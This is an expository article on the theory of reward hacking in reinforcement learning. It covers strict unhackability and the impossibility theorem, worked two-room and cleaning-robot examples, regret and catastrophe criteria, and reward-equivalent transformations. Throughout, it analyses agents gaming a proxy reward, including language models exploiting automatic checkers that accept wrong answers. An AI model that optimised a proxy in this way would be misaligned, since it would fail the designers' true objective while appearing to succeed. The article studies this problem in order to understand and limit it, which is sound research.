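# Weaker definitions of reward hackability: regret bounds and distances between reward functions

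## Strict unhackability and why it almost never holds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers write the reward function by hand or train it on human judgements, but for most real tasks it doesn't capture exactly what they want. The reward the designer cares about is the true reward, R, and the one the agent optimises is the proxy reward, R̃. Reward hacking occurs when optimising R̃ leads to poor results under R. In one racing game, for example, a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the track.

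In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when reward hacking can happen. Under their strict standard, a proxy is safe only if raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. They proved that almost no proxy meets this standard. Much of the later theory concerns weaker standards that a useful proxy could meet, such as a cap on the true return an optimiser can lose or a small distance between R and R̃. All of this work uses the same few concepts from reinforcement learning, and one geometric fact about them makes the strict standard so hard to meet.

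### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from the start is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards that π collects. A reward function's policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by their return.

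Skalse and colleagues use an MDP small enough to work through by hand. It has two rooms, left and right. At every step the agent chooses which room to be in next, and the move always succeeds. The agent starts in either room with probability ½, and the discount factor γ is ½. There are four deterministic policies: always go left (Left), always go right (Right), remain in the starting room (Stay), and change rooms at every step (Swap).

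The easiest way to get at a policy's return is to record first where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of π is a vector with one entry for each pair of state and action:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Under the policy Left, the agent starts in the left room half the time and stays there, which contributes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 to the entry "in left, go left". The other half of the time it starts on the right and spends one step crossing, which contributes ½ + ¼ + … = 1. The average is 1.5. The crossing step happens half the time, so the entry "in right, go left" is 0.5. The entries for the other three policies are calculated the same way, and each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2.

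| Policy | in left, go left | in left, go right | in right, go left | in right, go right | Return under R | Return under R̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns use a pair of reward functions that will be useful below. R pays 5 for crossing from left to right, 1 for staying in the right room, and nothing otherwise. R̃ pays 3 for crossing from left to right, 2 for crossing back, and 1 for staying on the right. To get a return, multiply each occupancy by the reward for that entry and add:

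J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · η(s, a).

For Right under R, this is 0.5 × 5 + 1.5 × 1 = 4. The formula is linear in η, so if one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs under any reward function. Theorists prefer to work with occupancy measures because return is not linear in the action probabilities.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of possible occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces defined by linear constraints. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this set is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures and has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With two rooms and two actions, the set has two dimensions, and the four deterministic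 policies are the corners of a flat quadrilateral, in the order Left, Stay, Right, Swap. Every stochastic policy is a point on its edge or inside it. Dividing each action's occupancy in a state by the total for that state recovers the policy in every state it visits.

### The definition, and a robot that cleans three rooms

Write J for the true return and J̃ for the proxy return. The pair R and R̃ is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

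J(π) < J(π′) and J̃(π) > J̃(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. It can still be unhackable if one of the two rewards, proxy or true, gives two policies equal value and the other gives them different values.

Two kinds of pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. In the first, R and R̃ order policies the same way, which makes them equivalent. Equivalent rewards need not be identical, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a potential shaping term preserves the ordering. In the second, one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy has the same return under it. A trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to any reward, but it is useless. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

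The definition deliberately assumes nothing about how the agent searches for good policies, because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood. Training often stops at mediocre policies and sometimes jumps suddenly to much better ones. In one case, a simulated cheetah discovered a cartwheel so much faster than its earlier gaits that it broke the simulator. If nobody can predict which policies the agent will find, it is safer to compare every pair it might reach. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition for language models, replacing the discounted return with the mean reward over prompts and responses.

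In their cleaning robot example, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, a proxy of [1, 1, 0]. This pair of rewards is unhackable. A set of rooms that scores higher than another under the proxy gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so its true return is never lower. If the owner asks only for the attic, a proxy of [1, 0, 0], the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 under the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the true returns are 1 and 2.

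Ignoring differences in value between rooms is likewise safe in some cases and not in others. With true values of [1, 1.5, 2], the instruction "clean all the rooms", a proxy of [1, 1, 1], is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3). Skalse and colleagues conclude, roughly, that a designer can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. They found no simple rule beyond checking every pair of room sets.

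All of this holds only if the robot's policies are deterministic. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a policy that cleans the attic with probability ½ and otherwise cleans nothing scores ½, while a policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0. Under the true reward, the attic policy still scores ½, but the kitchen policy scores 1. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable once randomized policies are allowed.

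### Once policies can be stochastic

The coin toss is no quirk of the cleaning robot. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers any finite MDP and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy reachable from it by small enough changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. Corollary 1 applies this to the set of all stationary policies, those that look only at the current state. (The paper's abstract puts it more briefly, as the claim that one of the two rewards must be constant, and so leaves out the equivalent pairs.)

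The proof is shortest for non-stationary policies, which can also depend on the history. Suppose R and R̃ are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy π* is best under both. Otherwise, any policy that is best under R and any policy that is best under R̃ would each beat the other under the reward it maximizes, which the definition forbids. By the same reasoning, some policy π₀ is worst under both.

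We can mix these two policies by tossing a biased coin before the first step, then following π* throughout with probability λ and π₀ throughout with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's true and proxy returns both increase linearly from their lowest possible values to their highest. So for any policy π, exactly one value of λ, α, gives the mixture the same true return as π, and exactly one value, β, gives it the same proxy return. Suppose α and β differ, say α < β. Then a mixture with λ between them has a higher true return than π but a lower proxy return, so the pair is hackable, contrary to our assumption. Therefore α = β for every policy. This means each policy is the same fraction of the way from the worst return to the best under both rewards, so the two orderings are identical.

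A stationary policy has no memory, so it cannot reproduce a coin toss that selects one of two policies at the start and follows it throughout. In a hallway, mixing the action probabilities of "always go left" and "always go right" gives an agent that picks a direction at random at every step. However, *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) cites a long-standing textbook result that, under mild conditions, a stationary policy can match the occupancy measure of any policy with memory when states and actions are countable. Policies with equal occupancy measures have equal return under every reward function, so the mixing argument also applies to the set of all stationary policies.

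It doesn't carry over to smaller sets, which may not contain the mixtures. For those, Skalse and colleagues use the geometry. They show that the occupancy measures of an open set of policies fill a small ball inside the polytope, with room to move in every direction the polytope allows. Inside that ball J and J̃ are two linear functions, each with a direction in which it rises fastest. Draw these directions as arrows r and r̃ of length 1, at an angle θ to each other. If the arrows differ, take a small step along r − r̃. The true return changes in proportion to

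r · (r − r̃) = 1 − cos θ, which is positive,

and the proxy return in proportion to

r̃ · (r − r̃) = cos θ − 1, which is negative.

The two rewards rank the policies at the two ends of that step in opposite ways whenever the angle θ is above zero. If θ is zero, both returns rise in the same direction, and because they are linear, their agreement inside the ball extends to every policy. Linearity is the obstacle, because two linear functions that rise in the same direction on a set with volume cannot differ in detail, as two curved functions can.

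In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) later proved the theorem again without using linearity. They used the gradients of the two returns with respect to the action probabilities to check whether some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. They needed this more general argument because they were studying errors in the agent's model of the environment, and return is not linear in that model. The same impossibility result holds for these errors.

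In the two-room example, the pair in the table is unhackable on the four deterministic policies. R ranks them, from worst to best, Left, Stay, Right, Swap, and R̃ keeps that order except that it ties Left with Stay. But the pair is hackable if we include a slightly random version of Left that goes right 2 times in 29 (about 7%) when the agent is in the left room. The occupancy measure of this policy is exactly nine parts Left to one part Swap, so its true return is 0.5 and its proxy return is 1.4. Stay has a return of 1 under both, so the proxy ranks the altered policy above Stay and the true reward ranks it below. The deterministic policies didn't reveal this disagreement because the proxy ties Left with Stay.

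Theorem 1 still applies if we count only the policies a sensible learning algorithm might end up with, whether we take those to be good policies or nearly deterministic ones. Corollary 2 covers both the set of policies whose return is within some ε of the best and the set of policies that in every state give at least one action a probability of δ or more, with δ below 1. Each set contains an open set, however small ε is and however close δ is to 1, so the theorem applies to it.

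In the table, the altered Left is already about 93% deterministic, and shrinking the alteration doesn't remove the disagreement, because any blend of Left with a share of Swap below one fifth has a true return under 1 and a proxy return over 1. The two rewards also disagree near the top. Blending the occupancy of Swap with 1% of Left gives a true return of 4.95 and a proxy return of 4.96, while blending it with 3% of Right gives 4.97 and 4.94. All of these are within 0.06 of the best possible return of 5, but the two rewards still rank the blends in opposite ways. Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy doesn't prevent this either, because a small ball around a policy also has volume.

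### Finite sets of policies

When the set of policies is finite, however, as the set of all deterministic policies is, every true reward R has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it (Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues). The proof gradually changes the reward function from R to −R, which reverses every comparison between policies. Some comparison must be the first to reverse, and it passes through a tie before it does. The reward function at that tie is unhackable with respect to R because no comparison has reversed yet, but it is not equivalent to R because it ties two policies that R ranks differently. R̃ in the table is a proxy of this kind, with Left and Stay tied.

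The path also has to avoid trivial rewards, which requires a stronger assumption than the one in the original statement. Skalse and colleagues asked only for two policies with different occupancy measures. Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that the occupancy measures must also not all lie on one line. With just two policies, there is only one comparison to make. A proxy that matches the true reward's ranking is equivalent to it, one that reverses the ranking is hackable, and one that ranks the policies equally is trivial, so no unhackable proxy is both nontrivial and non-equivalent.

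Unhackability can be useful even when it holds only on a small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a pair of reward functions unhackable relative to just two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. This means that optimising the repaired proxy does not produce a policy that is worse than the reference under the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability on the set of all policies.

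Intuitively, a good proxy is a simpler version of the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues define simplification separately from unhackability. A proxy R̃ is a simplification of the true reward R if it never reverses a strict comparison, keeps every tie, and adds at least one new tie. Simplification is narrower than unhackability, which also lets a proxy break ties. For the cleaning robot, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1] are unhackable, but the proxy is not a simplification because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues compare simplification with quantilization, which picks at random among the top n% of policies and so has much the same effect as declaring them all equal.

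Theorem 3 says when a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite set. Group the policies that have equal true returns. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the occupancy measures of the whole set differ, and D′ the number of independent directions in which they differ within the groups. A simplification must leave the return flat along all D′ of those directions. If D′ is at most D − 2, there is still enough freedom to slide from R towards −R without passing through a trivial reward, and the argument from Theorem 2 goes through. If D′ is larger, the only freedom left is to rescale R. (The published statement counts independent occupancy vectors instead of differences between them. Since all occupancy vectors have the same total, that makes D one too large, and the theorem would then promise simplifications that the paper's own two-state example rules out.)

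That example shows how little slack there can be. Four policies have 24 possible strict orderings, and Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The table explains why. The two diagonals of the quadrilateral cross, and for every reward function

J(Left) + J(Right) = 1.5 · J(Stay) + 0.5 · J(Swap).

So no reward function can place Left and Right both above Stay and Swap, for instance, and checking the remaining cases leaves 12 possible orderings. Simplifying one of these orderings is just as constrained. For the ordering Left, Stay, Right, Swap, a proxy can tie the bottom two or the top two. If it ties Stay with Right and reverses nothing, all four returns are equal. Any three-way tie also makes the fourth return equal. In terms of Theorem 3, D is 2, so a proxy can introduce only one tie without making all four returns equal.

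Some policy sets are infinite but have no volume, such as a set containing a single policy and all the mixtures of two others. Only some of these sets allow simplifications, and Skalse and colleagues leave the general case open.

I wouldn't rely much on the finite results to find safe proxies. The proofs construct R̃ from R, which the designer doesn't have. Many learning algorithms also use stochastic policies, if only to explore, and in the two-room example the guarantee fails as soon as policies are even slightly random.

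### What hackability does not imply

The impossibility result is easy to overstate, because a pair is hackable if even one change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. An optimiser might never make that change, or the change might hardly matter. In the table, Swap is the best policy under both R and R̃, so an agent that fully optimised R̃ would lose no true return. The pair is still hackable, but the disagreement near the top lowers true return by only 0.02, while the best and worst policies differ by 5.

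A hackable proxy does not always get hacked, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and experiments support this. They cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed proxies by hand for a range of environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Karwowski and colleagues ran a much larger test on small artificial MDPs, including grid worlds and randomly generated environments, and made their proxies by blending the true reward with a second random one. By Theorem 1, any of these proxies that ranked policies differently from the true reward was hackable, yet the true return rose and then fell with harder optimisation in only 19.3% of the experiments. Random rewards in toy environments are, however, a weak guide to how often a real proxy will fail.

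Part of the gap comes from the symmetry of the definition, which counts a policy with low proxy return and high true return against the proxy, just as it does the reverse. Most such policies are harmless because an optimiser will never come across them. In the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. The paper makes an exception for simple policies of this kind. An agent may find those early in training, when they make the proxy look trustworthy, and abandon them later as the proxy return rises and the true return falls.

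One response is to apply the strict definition only to the policies that training passes through. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this for language models trained against an automatic checker that accepts or rejects their answers. The proxy return is the probability p that the checker accepts an answer. If a share h of accepted answers is wrong, the true return is p(1 − h), the probability that an answer is both accepted and correct. In the paper's idealised model of training, the true return can fall only while p is rising. The two returns therefore rank some pair of policies from the run in opposite ways exactly when, at some moment, p times the growth rate of h exceeds (1 − h) times the growth rate of p. One such moment is enough, even if the true return later recovers. Growth in h alone does not guarantee such a moment, because p may rise fast enough to keep the true return from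 falling.

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward function for a narrow task cannot be kept safely apart from broad human values, because if the narrow reward is treated as a proxy for the broad one, the pair will be hackable. They also conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Theorem 1 does imply that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, at least for finite MDPs and rewards that depend only on the current step. But it implies that they cannot be safely optimized only if "safely" means that no change of policy could ever raise proxy return while lowering true return, even slightly. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and they suggest ignoring disagreements where the loss is below some threshold.

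## Counting only costly disagreements between proxy and true reward

Skalse and colleagues used the name "approximate unhackability" for a standard that ignores disagreements that cause only small losses. They also suggested "probabilistic unhackability", which weights each misordered pair of policies by how likely an optimiser is to come across it. They only sketched these ideas, but later papers help show what each could guarantee.

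### Ignoring small losses

A proxy is approximately unhackable, with tolerance ε, if for every two policies π and π′

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) implies J(π) − J(π′) ≤ ε.

This means that no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return by more than ε. Setting ε to zero gives the strict definition. The smallest ε for which a proxy meets this condition measures how much true return an optimiser can lose by raising the proxy return.

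For the two-room example, that number is 1.5. Blending the occupancy measures of Left and Swap in equal parts gives a policy with the same proxy return as Right but a true return of only 2.5 instead of 4. A blend with slightly more Swap has a higher proxy return than Right, but its true return is lower by just under 1.5, or nearly 30% of the range between the best and worst policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly relaxes the definition for errors in an agent's model of its environment. It calls two models ε-exploitable only if there are two policies such that the first has a return more than ε higher under one model, and the second has a return more than ε higher under the other. This is more lenient than the formula above, which sets a margin only on the true return. It doesn't count a switch that looks better by ε or less in the agent's model, even if the switch is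 far worse in reality.

In exchange, the paper gets a positive result. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action (in total variation distance, the most by which the two models can differ on the probability of any set of next states). The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The two models are ε-unexploitable on every set of policies whenever the effective horizon is at most

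H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The proof uses a known bound on how far a policy's returns under two models can differ. If they never differ by more than ε, one policy's return cannot be more than ε higher than another's under one model and more than ε lower under the other, because the differences for the two policies would have to add up to more than 2ε. For a modelling error of δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the formula guarantees a tolerance of about 0.09, which is under 1% of the highest possible return of 10. With the same δ and γ = 0.99, the tolerance is about 9, or 9% of the highest possible return of 100.

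A cruder version of this argument works for rewards. If R and R̃ never differ by more than c on any state and action, then J and J̃ never differ by more than c/(1 − γ), and no policy change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by more than 2c/(1 − γ). This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the two-room example c is 2, so the bound is 8, which exceeds the true return's whole range of 5. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) add in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful c exists.

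### Counting how often the rewards disagree

To make probabilistic unhackability precise, one would choose a distribution over pairs of policies and measure

P(J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π)).

It is hard to choose the distribution over pairs of policies. It should reflect which policies an optimiser will compare, and as Skalse and colleagues point out, that requires assumptions about the optimiser. Optimisers move towards the policies with the highest proxy return, so the easy option of treating all pairs as equally likely can give too little weight to an error that is rare overall but occurs among those policies.

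Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how harmful disagreements between proxy and true reward can be. Their model compares states of the world instead of policies. Humans give each of n states a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the agent's values differ from theirs on at most a fraction β of the states. The agent then optimises with increasing power until nearly all the probability is on the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if this drives expected human value down to that of the worst state, whatever the starting distribution and optimisation method.

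Suppose humans consider no state perfect, so they value every state below 1, and they do not value all states equally. Then catastrophic values can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/n. Misvaluing one state is enough, because the agent can give the worst state a value of 1. If β is below 1/n, the test permits no errors.

In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.0. With only four settings, counting misordered pairs would reveal the error, since the agent reverses three of the six comparisons. But moving one setting from the bottom to the top of a ranking of n settings reverses only 2/n of the comparisons. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so the same error would reverse only about 0.2% of the comparisons.

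The result is slightly better if humans consider some states perfect. The agent must then undervalue all of them as well as overvalue a bad one, so with m perfect states and at least three different human values, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/n. But Cross and colleagues also study a continuous world in which value differences below a set tolerance don't count as errors. In that world, catastrophic values pass the test however small β is. So a test can ignore small errors and limit the frequency of large ones without ruling out disaster.

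These are existence results, so they don't show how likely training is to produce such an agent. They also depend on unlimited optimisation, which is why Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit it. Still, they are a good reason not to trust an error rate measured on random cases.

The alternative is to look only at the policies a particular optimiser visits, as Karwowski and colleagues do with a measure they call normalised drop height. They rescale returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, optimise the proxy with increasing pressure, and record how far the true return ends up below its highest point along the way. This shows both whether the true return fell and by how much. But the result applies to one optimisation method on one problem, and measuring it requires the true reward.

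### What a regret criterion has to specify

Most later theory measures how bad a proxy is by its regret, the true return lost by following it. Papers define regret differently, so a proxy can have very low regret under one definition and high regret under another.

Worst-case regret is the largest loss of true return from switching between any two policies without lowering the proxy return. Optimal-policy regret compares only the proxy's best policy with the true reward's best policy. In the two-room example, worst-case regret is 30% of the range, while optimal-policy regret is zero because Swap is best under both rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, bound the loss for optimal policies only. That is enough if training reaches the proxy's optimum, but training often stops elsewhere. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*,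 therefore bound the loss over all pairs of policies.

The two papers also measure loss in different units. Gleave and colleagues bound the absolute loss in terms of the size of the reward function. An absolute loss means little by itself because, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, a regret of 1 under R becomes a regret of 10 under 10R, although both rewards have the same best policies. Dividing by the best policy's return fixes this, but the result then changes when a constant is added to every reward. Measuring the share of attainable value that a policy loses avoids both problems. Skalse and colleagues do this in *STARC* by dividing the loss by the range of the true reward, which is the gap in return between its best and worst policies. They argue that an agent that loses almost everything its choices could affect has suffered a large loss, even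 when the reward function contains much bigger numbers.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that, when regret is measured this way, no policy can guarantee to lose less than half the value without some way to learn about the true reward. For example, suppose the true reward could be either R or −R. A policy 70% of the way from worst to best under R is only 30% of the way under −R, so it loses 30% in the first case and 70% in the second. The two losses always add up to 100%, so one of them must be at least half.

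*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports both average and worst-case loss for learned decision rules. It divides the average loss by the average range across situations, and the largest loss by the largest range in any situation. A rule can therefore score well on both measures even if it makes the worst possible choice where stakes are low.

All these measures use the best policy, or the better policy of a pair, as the standard. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a base policy, meaning a known and acceptable way of behaving. They count optimisation as reward hacking when it leaves the true return below the base policy's.

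### The same angle in two environments

An idealised example, not taken from these papers, shows how much the criteria can differ. Suppose the occupancy measures of all policies fill a disc of radius 1. Real occupancy measures form a polytope, but a polygon with many corners is close to a disc. Let R and R̃ be arrows of length 1 at an angle θ of less than 90 degrees. A policy's return is how far its point lies from the centre in the direction of the arrow, so the true return ranges from −1 to 1.

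The worst-case regret comes from the longest step that leaves the proxy return unchanged, which is a diameter of the disc at right angles to R̃. This step has length 2 and can lower the true return by 2 sin θ, so the worst-case regret is sin θ times the range of the true return. Tilting the step towards R̃, so that the proxy return rises, makes the true loss smaller.

The proxy's best policy is the point on the rim in the direction of R̃. Its true return is cos θ and the best possible is 1, so optimal-policy regret is (1 − cos θ)/2 as a fraction of the range of true returns. For the probabilistic criterion, if we draw two policies uniformly at random from the disc, the line between them is equally likely to point in any direction, so the two rewards rank them in opposite orders with probability θ/180, with θ in degrees.

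Suppose a second environment has the same disc squeezed to a tenth of its width along R, with the other direction unchanged. The agent's choices now have much less influence on what the designer cares about, but just as much on the irrelevant things that the proxy also rewards. The angle between R and R̃ is still θ. To find the regret, we stretch the disc back into a circle and adjust the arrows so that every policy keeps its ranking. The new angle θ′ satisfies tan θ′ = 10 tan θ, so an angle of 10 degrees becomes about 60. The formulas above then apply to θ′.

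| Criterion, for an angle of 10 degrees | Round disc | Squeezed disc |
|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | hackable | hackable |
| Worst-case regret | 17% | 87% |
| Optimal-policy regret | 0.8% | 25% |
| Random pairs in the wrong order | 6% | 34% |

The strict definition does not distinguish between angles above zero. The two kinds of regret shrink at different rates as the angle decreases. On the round disc, halving a small angle halves worst-case regret but cuts optimal-policy regret to about a quarter.

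Regret depends on the environment as well as the rewards. Squeezing the disc raises worst-case regret fivefold, although neither reward function changes. The absolute loss falls from about 0.35 to 0.17 because there is much less true return to lose. A theorem that bounds regret using a distance between rewards therefore needs a constant that can depend on the environment, as in the soundness result for STARC distances. Gleave and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. If reward depends only on the state, all policies then have equal returns, so even a completely wrong proxy causes no regret.

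### A proxy that permits everything

A proxy can meet the strict definition without having bounded regret, so bounded regret is not a looser version of that definition. For example, the trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it is strictly unhackable with any true reward, and therefore approximately unhackable at every tolerance. But its worst-case regret is 100% unless the true reward is also trivial, because switching from the best policy to the worst does not lower the proxy return.

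The definitions differ because the strict one counts a change of policy only if the proxy return rises, while *STARC* also counts changes that leave it the same. Counting ties makes sense for a trivial proxy, because an agent that optimises a constant has no reason to choose a good policy over a terrible one. But it also makes regret jump suddenly. If R̃ is R multiplied by a tiny positive number, the two rewards rank all policies identically and regret is zero, but multiplying by exactly zero raises regret to 100%.

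On the set of all stochastic policies, ties matter only for trivial proxies. With any other proxy, a tiny change to one of two tied policies breaks the tie, so the largest loss is the same, or arbitrarily close, whether or not ties count. Ties matter more on smaller sets. The two-room proxy is unhackable on the four deterministic policies, but it ties Stay with Left, and moving from Stay to Left lowers the true reward by 1, or 20% of the range. Similar ties arise when a language model trains against an automatic checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the reward doesn't change when probability moves from correct answers to wrong ones that the checker also accepts. A strict comparison of the policies before and after doesn't count this as reward hacking, but worst-case regret includes the loss.

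Neither unhackability nor low regret implies the other. A proxy at a small angle to the true reward can have low regret even though it is hackable. A trivial proxy is unhackable but has the highest regret possible. If the permitted regret is zero, the regret criterion is stricter than unhackability. For a non-trivial true reward on the set of all stochastic policies, it accepts only proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

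### When a loss becomes a catastrophe

A regret of 17% could mean that an agent is slightly less useful than it might have been, or that it has done serious damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that hackability is even less informative, because we can know that the proxy misorders some pair of policies without knowing whether the agent's final policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic.

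They object to measuring performance against the best policy because an agent can fall far short of it and still improve matters. They also object to measuring against the worst policy, because only a malicious agent would aim for it, and the usual worry about AI is that it causes harm as a by-product of pursuing something else.

This second objection is also a problem for dividing by the range. Suppose the best policy has a return of 10, having no agent gives 8, losing everything people have built gives 0, and deliberate cruelty gives −990. The range is then 1,000, so an agent that destroys everything people have built has an optimal-policy regret of only 1%.

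Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. Baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, so they need a second point to measure how bad the harm is. This is orthogonal value, the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is a random sequence of states, independent of the true reward, drawn from the distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

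V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

At η = 0 the threshold is the baseline value, and at η = 1 an agent at the threshold has undone all the benefits that set the baseline apart from an arbitrary world. Cross and colleagues also use the term η-catastrophic, but their η is a level of human value that optimisation ends at or below. V averages over the designer's uncertainty, including uncertainty about how to write down their own preferences, so it evaluates the process of designing an agent more than any one finished agent.

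The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid with one good cell and one bad cell, both placed randomly. People have already moved the state close to the good cell, and without an agent they would keep moving it closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from further improvement. A course of events chosen without knowing where the good and bad cells are has an expected return of 0. An agent is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if its expected return is 3.9 or less.

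A bad position on a grid is not a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss the building game Minecraft. A designer has spent a long time building a city and is considering whether to let an AI help. Very short programs can fill the world with random blocks or with only air, and either would destroy the city. Most people would accept that as a catastrophe within the game. Losing the city is still much better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings.

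The Minecraft argument is informal. The definition makes sense only where baseline value is higher than orthogonal value, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases but cannot guarantee. The shortest program also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though they consider such languages pathological.

They also criticise the base-policy standard of Laidlaw and colleagues. An agent can do worse than a very good base policy and still be useful, and a single reference point cannot distinguish a slight shortfall from a disaster. Two reference points solve both problems, but the designer then has to estimate both what would happen without the agent and what an arbitrary world would be worth. Regret as a share of the range requires neither estimate, since it depends only on the two reward functions and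 the environment.

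## Rewards that rank policies identically, and the EPIC and DARD distances

If a small distance between R and R̃ guaranteed low regret, designers could judge a proxy without training an agent on it. A useful distance has to ignore exactly those differences between rewards that leave the policy ordering unchanged. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two rewards at every entry, doesn't do this. In the two-room example, it puts R and 100R 505 apart even though they rank all policies identically. It also puts 0.01R and −0.01R only 0.1 apart, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that more extreme factors can make the first distance arbitrarily large and the second arbitrarily small.

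### Three changes that preserve the ordering

Skalse and Abate show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) when two reward functions order policies identically. For rewards R(s, a, s′), which depend on the next state s′ as well as the state and action, this happens if and only if the two functions differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

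Positive scaling is the simplest. It multiplies every return by the same number, as 100R does.

Potential shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 0 in the left room and 4 in the right, and γ = ½, then crossing to the right earns 2 more, crossing back earns 4 less, and staying on the right earns 2 less. The four returns become −2, −1, 2 and 3, each 2 lower than before. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

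S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average for each state and action. Suppose moves fail one time in five, and R gives 5 for choosing to cross to the right. A reward function that gives 10 if the crossing succeeds and −15 if it fails has the same average, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so every policy has the same expected return under both.

To show that nothing else preserves the ordering, Skalse and Abate count dimensions. After averaging over next states, a reward function is a list of |S||A| numbers. The lists that give every policy a return of zero form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. The shaping terms whose potential averages zero over the starting states form a space of the same dimension inside it, so the two spaces are the same. If two non-trivial rewards order policies identically, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a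 constant, because return is linear in the occupancy measure. Scaling one reward by that multiple and adding a shaping term that contributes the constant therefore gives the other reward, up to differences that average out over next states.

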